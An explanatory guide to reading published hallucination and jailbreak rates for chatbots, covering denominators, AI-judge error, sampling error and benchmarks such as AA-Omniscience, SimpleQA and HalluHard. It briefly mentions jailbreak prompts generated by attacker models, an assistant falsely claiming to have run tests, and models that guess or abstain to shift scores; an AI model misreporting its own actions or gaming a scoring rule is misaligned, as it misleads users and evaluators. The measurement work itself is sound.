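# How to read published hallucination and jailbreak rates for AI chatbots

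## What a published error rate for a chatbot measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots sometimes present falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Users can also sometimes get them to give help that their rules forbid, which is called jailbreaking. The companies that build the models, independent testers, academics and fact-checkers all publish rates for both failures. People use these rates to choose a product or to decide whether a new version is safer than the old one.

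When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, reported a rate of 51%. Both rates can be correct because the two testers used different test cases and conditions, and Artificial Analysis excludes questions the model answered correctly from the total it divides by.

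### The model and the deployed system

The model is the trained network alone. Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with the company's standing instructions, filters that block some requests or replies, settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers, and often web search. Any of these can change the error rate, so a published rate applies to the configuration that was tested.

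OpenAI notes under the launch post's tables that each score is the highest at any effort setting. Its staff ran the tests in a research environment or through the developer interface, so the output may differ slightly from that of ChatGPT, which has different instructions and tools. The independent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is less like everyday use. Models must answer its 6,000 questions from memory, without search or documents, and are told to answer only if they are confident. A chatbot with web search could presumably look up many of the answers.

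Developers publish most of their safety figures in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, hallucinations, health advice and much else, and the company has revised it several times since launch. Many of the figures in such a card describe the model alone, not the product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, to see how the underlying model behaves, but kept the relevant protections in place for the tests concerning users under 18. A reader therefore has to check which safeguards were active for each table.

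The effect of the surrounding system can vary from model to model. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave its models office tasks designed to invite mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases on its own, and in 8.0% when it was given a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, which is included by default for users. For Astra, the same policy lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Readers therefore can't apply a standard reduction to a bare model's rate to get the product's rate.

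### From a vague concept to a number

A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, so 42 false replies in 1,000 is a rate of 4.2%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use an account from the social sciences to explain how such a number is produced. The evaluator starts with a broad concept, like safety or reliability, which different people understand differently. They then define what counts as a failure, over which cases and under what conditions. Finally, they write a test, which consists of a list of inputs and a procedure for marking the replies, and run it to get the number.

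An assistant's reliability could be defined by the share of factual questions in a given month that it answers with at least one false statement. To measure this, an evaluator might draw 1,000 questions at random from that month's logs and have a grader check the replies against reference works. The grader might find false statements in 42 replies.

The definition fixes a true rate, which is the rate someone would find by checking every case in the population without a mistake. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. Almost nobody ever observes it, and the published figure is an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that anyone who compares two published rates is making a claim about two target quantities, and that the claim fails if those quantities are of different kinds. Similarly, in a medical trial, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because its two-year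 survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year survival rate.

Things can go wrong at each step. A definition can be exact but useless, such as one that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, an example from the same paper. A test can also fail to match a good definition. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study, each of which was meant to break the big providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it. The test counts answering those last two as failures, even though there is nothing wrong with answering them. Both problems weaken a test's validity, the extent to which it measures what its makers claim it measures.

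### Three populations of cases

The choice of test cases is probably the biggest source of confusion. Testers prefer hard items because easy ones no longer separate strong models. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult enough. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and its system card's hallucination test uses chats that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns in both places that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

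Ordinary use is a different population, usually called production traffic. It consists of the real conversations people have with a deployed system, including dull ones. Inputs that an adversary chooses in order to cause a failure are another population. For example, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a tester counts as achieved, and it describes only this adversarial population.

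A chatbot's error rate can depend heavily on the questions it is asked. A hypothetical one might get 0.5% of everyday questions wrong and 40% of obscure ones.

- A tester who wants a demanding exam writes 1,000 obscure questions. The assistant gets 400 wrong, so its rate is 40%.
- In a sample of 10,000 real conversations, 9,800 contain everyday questions and 200 obscure ones. The assistant makes 49 errors on the former and 80 on the latter, 129 in all, which is about 1.3%.
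- A hostile user who has studied its weak spots sends 100 questions built on false premises, and it falls for 70 of them. Its rate is 70%.

All of these rates describe the same assistant, and each is correct for its own population. The example also shows why a large improvement on a hard test may bring only a small one in real conversations. If the developer halves the error rate on obscure questions, the error rate on the exam drops from 40% to 20%, but the rate in real conversations drops only from 1.29% to 0.89%. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often each kind of question comes up, and mainly the developer has the logs that show this.

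Developers can try to make their tests more like real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding tool, Codex. It cautions that the results reflect use inside the company more than use outside it, because outside users have different tasks.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Even when a tester draws cases at random from the right population, the measured rate depends partly on chance, because another draw could have contained slightly more or fewer failures. This is sampling error, and its likely size can be calculated. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of roughly 1.8 percentage points either way when measured on 500 cases, and about 0.4 when measured on 10,000.

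The number of cases behind an error rate is essential information, but it is often missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that Astra's system card does not give the number of items in the internal hallucination test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run. That variation hardly matters for a score of 90%, but it can be as large as an error rate of 4%.

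Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall scores barely changed. This is decent evidence that the randomness in a model's replies averages out over 6,000 questions, but repeating the test doesn't show whether a different 6,000 would have been easier. Still, chance in which questions were picked can't plausibly account for the gap between the two Astra figures, 4% and 51%, so there must be another explanation.

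Systematic error does not shrink as the sample grows. It arises when the cases come from the wrong population, when the tester has configured the model wrongly, or when the marking is biased in one direction. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because of a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. Putting a million more health questions through the faulty set-up would have produced the same error and made the wrong scores look more precise. The 95% intervals that OpenAI prints beside some of its jailbreak results are useful, but intervals of this kind normally cover only sampling error.

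### The judge and its errors

Another AI model usually judges whether each reply is a failure, because human experts are slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real error, and it can flag a sound reply. Its true-positive rate is the share of real errors that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate mixes the two, as Chouldechova and colleagues set out:

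measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound replies. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 contain an error and the judge catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 are sound, and the judge flags 198 of those. That makes 288 flags and a measured rate of 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two thirds of the flags are false alarms, even though this judge gives the right verdict on about 98% of all replies. Sound replies outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than catching 90% of the bad ones.

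The same judge does very different damage at different true rates:

| True error rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 0.5% | 2.44% |
| 1% | 2.88% |
| 5% | 6.40% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

With this judge, even a perfect assistant would show an error rate of about 2%. A developer who halved its true error rate from 1% to 0.5% would see the published rate fall by only about 15%. When the true error rate is above 16.7%, the judge understates it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the general formula for this crossover in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a judge that looks for errors, the crossover equals the false-positive rate (here 2%) divided by the sum of that rate and the share of errors missed (here 10%).

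The judge in the example, with rates of 90% and 2%, is close to one measured in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In that paper, GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 true matches (87%) and wrongly declared a match in 3 of 94 other pairs (about 3%). Checking facts is a different task, though, and may well be harder. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a benchmark of AI judges on which accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

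### Working back to the true rate

If the judge's two rates are known, the formula runs backwards. Subtract the false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divide by the gap between the judge's two rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.88/88, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains a short derivation for AI judges. Lee and colleagues want evaluators to routinely report the corrected figure with an interval.

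Someone has to measure the judge's errors using a calibration set, which is a batch of replies that both humans and the judge have labelled. A larger test set is no substitute, because it reduces sampling error but not the judge's errors.

When error rates are low, the calibration has to be very precise. If humans confirm 200 replies as sound and the judge flags 4 of them, its estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but with so few cases the real value could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If it is 0.5%, a measured 2.88% implies a true error rate of 2.7%. If it is 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means zero. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, estimating the true error rate to within 0.2 percentage points would require roughly 24,000 sound replies checked by hand. Checking a random sample by hand, without an AI judge, would take about 9,500. It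 is less work for humans to recheck only the replies the judge flagged. In the example, they would reject 198 of the 288 flags and keep 90, giving a rate of 0.9%, which is below the true rate only because the judge missed some errors.

Comparing two assistants is also difficult because a judge may be better at marking one than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors are more often false alarms on the first system and misses on the second. They also cite an earlier jailbreak study, in which researchers noticed that their judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

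The correction does not always make such comparisons reliable. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of cases changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler doubts that evaluators can assume this from one model to the next. He used two AI judges to mark two models' answers to exam questions, and measured the gap between each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a gap of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Because the correction divides by that gap, it turns a small mismatch into a large error. When the two models shared a single calibration, one corrected comparison came out confidently in favour of the weaker model. Fiedler advises calibrating the judge on each model separately before sharing any calibration between them, but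 this takes much of the labour that sharing was supposed to save.

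## What counts as a hallucination, and what the rate is divided by

A judge needs a definition of hallucination before marking replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative that counts any output not grounded in the model's training data or the user's prompt. The choice matters when a statement is true but unsupported, or false but faithfully copied from a bad source. A practical definition has to cover both cases, so it should count any statement presented as fact that is false or that its claimed source does not support.

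### Four kinds of hallucination

This definition takes in four kinds of error, and a checker needs different evidence for each.

- A factual error conflicts with the world. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.
- An unsupported summary contains a claim that the summarised document does not bear out. The claim may happen to be true, but the checker compares it only with the document.
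- An invented citation names a source that does not exist. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting research that contained made-up cases, which they had believed were real.
- A false report of the assistant's own actions might be a claim to have run a program's tests when it never ran them. Only a log of what the assistant did can settle this.

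Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or reality. An intrinsic hallucination can occur even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1.

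Most tests cover only some of these errors. AA-Omniscience requires short answers from memory, so it can detect factual errors but not unsupported summaries or false reports of actions. A low rate on it is no evidence that an assistant's citations are real.

### Outdated facts, false sources and omissions

Suppose an assistant names someone as the current minister who left office last month. The statement was true when the developer collected the training data but is false when the user reads it. It is a hallucination under the definition above, unless the assistant gave the date its information applies to, but not under the definition based on training data. Jackson and colleagues accept that AA-Omniscience puts models with older training data at a disadvantage, because they want to reward recent knowledge. They consider the effect minimal, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern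 facts that first became available in 2025.

An assistant might also give the correct boiling point of ethanol and credit it to a paper that does not exist. A test that compares short answers with a reference answer would mark this as correct. It is still a hallucination, because the citation misleads the reader about what supports the claim. Citing a real paper that does not contain the figure is a hallucination for the same reason.

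A misleading omission isn't a hallucination if the definition covers only false or unsupported statements. For example, a summary of a drug trial could accurately report that patients' pain fell but leave out that a fifth of them dropped out because of side effects. Every sentence would be true and supported by the document, so the summary would contain no hallucination. It would contain one if it added that patients tolerated the drug well. Counting misleading omissions requires a broader definition, like the dictionary entry quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which includes misleading responses as well as false ones. The broader definition will produce a higher rate for the same replies.

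Even one-line answers need rulings of this sort. The judge in AA-Omniscience marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because the question asked for one decimal place, and 28.0 is incorrect. "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. If a model says it doesn't know but adds two possible names, the answer counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. The original instructions to the judge require a number to match the reference to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73.

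### Six denominators

Once the judge has labelled every reply, the number of failures is fixed, but the rate still depends on what the evaluator divides that number by. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 150 wrongly, and abstains on the other 250 by saying that it does not know.

| Wrong answers divided by | Calculation | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
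| All questions | 150 / 1,000 | 15% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Attempted questions | 150 / 750 | 20% | How often an answer is wrong, once given |
| Questions not answered correctly | 150 / 400 | 37.5% | How often the assistant gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 20% figure, while the 37.5% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how readily a model makes up answers.

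Longer replies contain many claims, so evaluators can also calculate the rate per claim, per reply or per conversation. For example, 100 conversations might contain 500 replies and 10,000 claims. If 100 of those claims are false, and they occur in 60 replies across 25 conversations, the error rate is 1% per claim, 12% per reply and 25% per conversation. OpenAI reports rates both per claim and per reply.

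An assistant can lower its rate per claim by padding its replies with obvious truths. If 2 of the 20 claims in a reply are false, the rate is 10%, but adding 20 obvious truths cuts it to 5%. Padding doesn't lower a rate per reply, but that rate treats a reply with one small slip the same as one with ten serious errors. Kalai and colleagues count any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. In Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a task scores zero if the finished document contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

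### From a rate per claim to a rate per reply

A small error rate per claim can turn into a large one per reply. Let q be the chance that a claim is false and n the number of claims in a reply. If errors are independent of each other, all n claims are true with probability (1 − q)^n, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
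| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

An assistant that gets 99% of its claims right would make at least one error in nearly two thirds of its 100-claim replies.

Errors within one reply are unlikely to be independent. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name will get much of a biography wrong at once, and an early mistake can lead to others that build on it. For a given rate per claim, this clustering means that fewer replies contain an error. At 1% per claim and 20 claims per reply, 1,000 replies contain about 200 false claims. If false claims always came in groups of five within a reply, only 40 replies would have any, which is 4% instead of the 18% the formula gives. If every reply were either entirely true or entirely false, 1% of replies would contain an error. The share of replies with an error can't exceed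 20%, which would require every false claim to be in a different reply, so the formula is close to the worst case when errors are rare.

Readers cannot convert a published rate per reply into a rate per claim unless they know how long the replies were and how the errors were distributed among them.

### AA-Omniscience worked through

AA-Omniscience divides by the questions a model did not answer correctly:

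hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives the same definition for the current version of the test. The share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly is this rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly (one minus its accuracy).

On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its accuracy was 67.2%. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, which is the share of wrong answers among the 32.8% of questions it did not answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions. It abstained on 6.6%, and the remaining 2.4% were partially correct. It got about 25% of the questions it attempted wrong, so reading the 72.6% as the share of its answers that were false would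 be an overestimate of almost threefold.

In late 2025, the data graphics site Voronoi wrongly presented figures from this test, which allows no web search, as what users encounter in real-world use.

The test also produces a net score, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate well above the 63.6% of its predecessor, Fable 5, but it also answered more questions correctly. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of all questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly, which gives a net score of about 43. Fable 5.1's net score was also about 43.

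An aggregator's listing for 7 November 2026 gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%, and GPT-6 Astra 61.6% and 49.8%. The figures for Fable 5.1 are consistent with Artificial Analysis's own page, where an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 imply that it answered 22% of the questions wrong. Astra's accuracy comes only from the aggregator, but its hallucination rate is close to the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported in September. The table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini's other figures are calculated from those two.

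| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 50% | 19% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |

*Leaving out partially correct answers.

Fable 5.1's published hallucination rate is 20 percentage points higher than Astra's, but the gap shrinks to 3 points when the denominator is all questions, and to less than 1 when it is only the questions each model answered. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly and abstains less often on the rest. Carbon's lead over both models, however, is large with any of these denominators, and so is Astra's improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points, so the share of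 all questions answered wrongly must have dropped by at least 44%.

Changing the denominator can even reverse a ranking. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 81% and 39%. Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. But of the questions each model answered, Haiku got about 58% wrong and GPT-5 about 56%, if partially correct answers are again left out.

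The published rate can also get worse when a model learns something. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, the rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, although it makes no new mistakes. This can affect rankings, because Artificial Analysis includes the rate in its overall Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With Fable 5.1's November figures, the two components contribute 8.34 points. If the model correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all from those on which it now abstains, the contribution would fall slightly, to 8.33.

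The November figures come from version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed questions that were so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had made public. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models' net scores fell. The hallucination rates of these two models changed little, from 72.6% to about 70% for Fable 5.1 and from 51% to 49.8% for Astra, so the new version does not explain the gap between them. Even these small changes are hard to interpret, because the judge named for version 1.1 is GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the original paper used a Gemini model.

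Fable 5.1's results also carry the label "default fallback". Scores with this label describe a combination of models, because Anthropic's fallback mechanism can pass messages that its safety system has flagged to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly on scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience.

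### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions in September, even though the test's instructions tell models it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing.

Part of their paper explains why models lack some answers. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it hasn't learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these birthdays, but they think that tests hinder this.

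Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains earns nothing. Under this scoring, guessing is better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher, and a developer who selects models by their scores will choose it.

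Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge rates replies from 1 to 10, but the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing some hallucinations. They doubt that more hallucination tests will help much as long as the tests that dominate the leaderboards reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing conclusive.

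### When abstaining pays

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 points at t = 0.9. At the 3-point penalty, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

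AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point per error, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third. They do not tell the models the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues think this matters. Without that information, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may both be answering reasonably under different assumptions about the penalty. Stating the threshold lets an evaluator vary it and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

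The proposal has limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the user and the task, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad and does not allow for hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues show that most tests give models an incentive to guess, but they do not report an experiment in which changing the scoring made models guess less.

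A penalty discourages a wrong answer only if the model can tell that it is likely to be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing and extends it to the reward models used in training, which can favour long and confident replies. But it also says that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it even when the penalty is 9 points. Training may contribute to this overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and they note that later training can disturb that match.

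*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to give a number for how confident it is in each answer. Training rewards the model both for being correct and for stating a confidence that fits the outcome. A model could earn part of this reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them, but the paper argues that its combined reward avoids this problem and improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

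### A perfect rate from never answering

An assistant that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, so its hallucination rate is 0% whether the denominator is all questions or only those it didn't answer correctly. If the denominator is attempted questions, the rate is undefined because the assistant attempted none.

Less extreme caution has a similar effect. Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence in each answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Its confidence is 95% on 400 questions, 70% on 300 and 20% on the remaining 300. The table uses AA-Omniscience's definition of the hallucination rate to show what happens if the model answers only above a certain level of confidence.

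| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 650 | 350 | 100% | 650 | 300 | −2,500 |
| Answers if over 50% sure | 590 | 110 | 27% | 590 | 480 | −400 |
| Answers if over 90% sure | 380 | 20 | 3% | 380 | 360 | 200 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 100% to 0%. Each of the first three policies is best under some penalty. Lowering the rate from 27% to 3% avoids 90 wrong answers but loses 210 correct ones. That is a good trade for questions about drug doses, but probably a bad one for a pub quiz.

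Gemini 4 Argon appears to reflect this kind of trade-off. It has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it is not among the top three models by net score, so its net score is at most 46. These figures imply that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstains or gives a partial answer on roughly half or more. Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 70% but answers 68% of the questions correctly.

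Even with a penalty for errors, a model can rank highly by not answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their original paper. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

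## Public hallucination tests and why their figures differ

Two tests with the same denominator can produce very different error rates for the same model because their tasks differ. In most public tests, the model answers short factual questions, summarises a supplied document, or writes long answers with citations.

### Short factual questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind, in 2024. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, such as a date or a name. An AI judge compares the reply with an answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Among everyday tasks, the test is most like looking up a single fact.

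OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models answering from memory, but testers also run it with web search on, which makes it mostly a measure of how well a model looks things up. With search, it is close to saturation, the point at which leading models score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that a search version of GPT-4o reached 90% accuracy and GPT-5 Thinking 95.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so even a perfect assistant would score about 97%. Faulty questions could account for as much as 60% of GPT-5 Thinking's apparent failures.

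Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, in 2025. They removed duplicates and wrong answers and cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

Google also runs a group of tests called FACTS, one of which checks how well models answer factual questions from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that this test uses Wikipedia as its answer key, so any mistakes in Wikipedia are also in the key. Google's own model leads the ranking.

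PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house test on publicly known facts about people. The only figures available for this report are second-hand and old. A blog post, The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, gives a hallucination rate of around 33% for OpenAI's o3 and a higher rate for o4-mini, both released in April 2025. According to the post, OpenAI had published no PersonQA result for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so readers can't use the 33% figure to judge a current product.

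How testers choose questions also affects the rate. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built an Arabic test from 1,500 initial questions. They removed unclear ones, tried the rest on several models and kept those most likely to cause hallucinations. They then added some questions without trying them on any model, partly to avoid bias. The final test has 827 questions.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 draft questions wrong, and the testers keep only those 200. Its error rate was 20% on the draft but will be close to 100% on the finished test. If a second model also got 200 draft questions wrong, but only 100 of them were among those the first model missed, its error rate on the finished test would be about 50%, even though the two models did equally well on the full draft.

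Alansari and Luqman had people, not an AI judge, mark the answers of 17 models. The markers also recorded when a model answered the main question correctly but added an invented detail. A judge that only compares the main answer with a key would miss the invented detail.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarise. Each model receives a document and must summarise it using only its contents, without web search. The task resembles pasting a report into a chatbot and asking for the main points. A detector called HHEM, which Vectara trained for the purpose, scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that it flags.

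A low rate here doesn't show that a model knows many facts, because the document supplies them. A model could also get a very low rate by copying a few sentences from the document word for word, which would make a faithful but poor summary.

Vectara's original test used short documents. A copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that Vectara was still using it in August 2025. Vectara has since switched to a richer, harder set of documents because too many models were clustered at the top of the old ranking. The same model can therefore have a higher hallucination rate on the new test without having become worse.

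Vectara's researchers also had doubts about automatic detectors like HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, in which a language model judges replies using examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The researchers use it for a separate leaderboard that covers summaries, question-answering and text written from tables of data. Anyone who quotes "the Vectara rate" therefore needs to give the date, the document set and the judge.

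### HalluHard: long answers with citations

Short questions and summaries are easy to mark, but people often ask chatbots for long explanations and then follow up. Fan and colleagues, at research institutes in Switzerland and Germany, designed HalluHard in February 2026 to resemble these conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Some of the law questions come from bar exams. Half of the research questions are based on papers cited 5 to 30 times, and half on papers cited more than 1,000 times.

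Each conversation has three answers. After the first and second, another AI model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine, and up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field.

For each of these claims, an AI judge searches the web for the cited source and reads passages from its full text, including PDFs. The claim fails if the reference is faulty or if the source does not support what the model wrote. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge reads the whole reply and fails it if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function.

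These are the rates for two leading models of the time, in percent:

| Field | Unit | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Claims | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | Claims | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | Claims | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | Replies | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
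| Average | Mixed | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* that Opus 4.5 with search gives incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. That figure averages three rates per claim with one rate per reply, so it is not the share of claims or of replies that are wrong. It also leaves out claims made without a citation, because the judge has no source to check them against.

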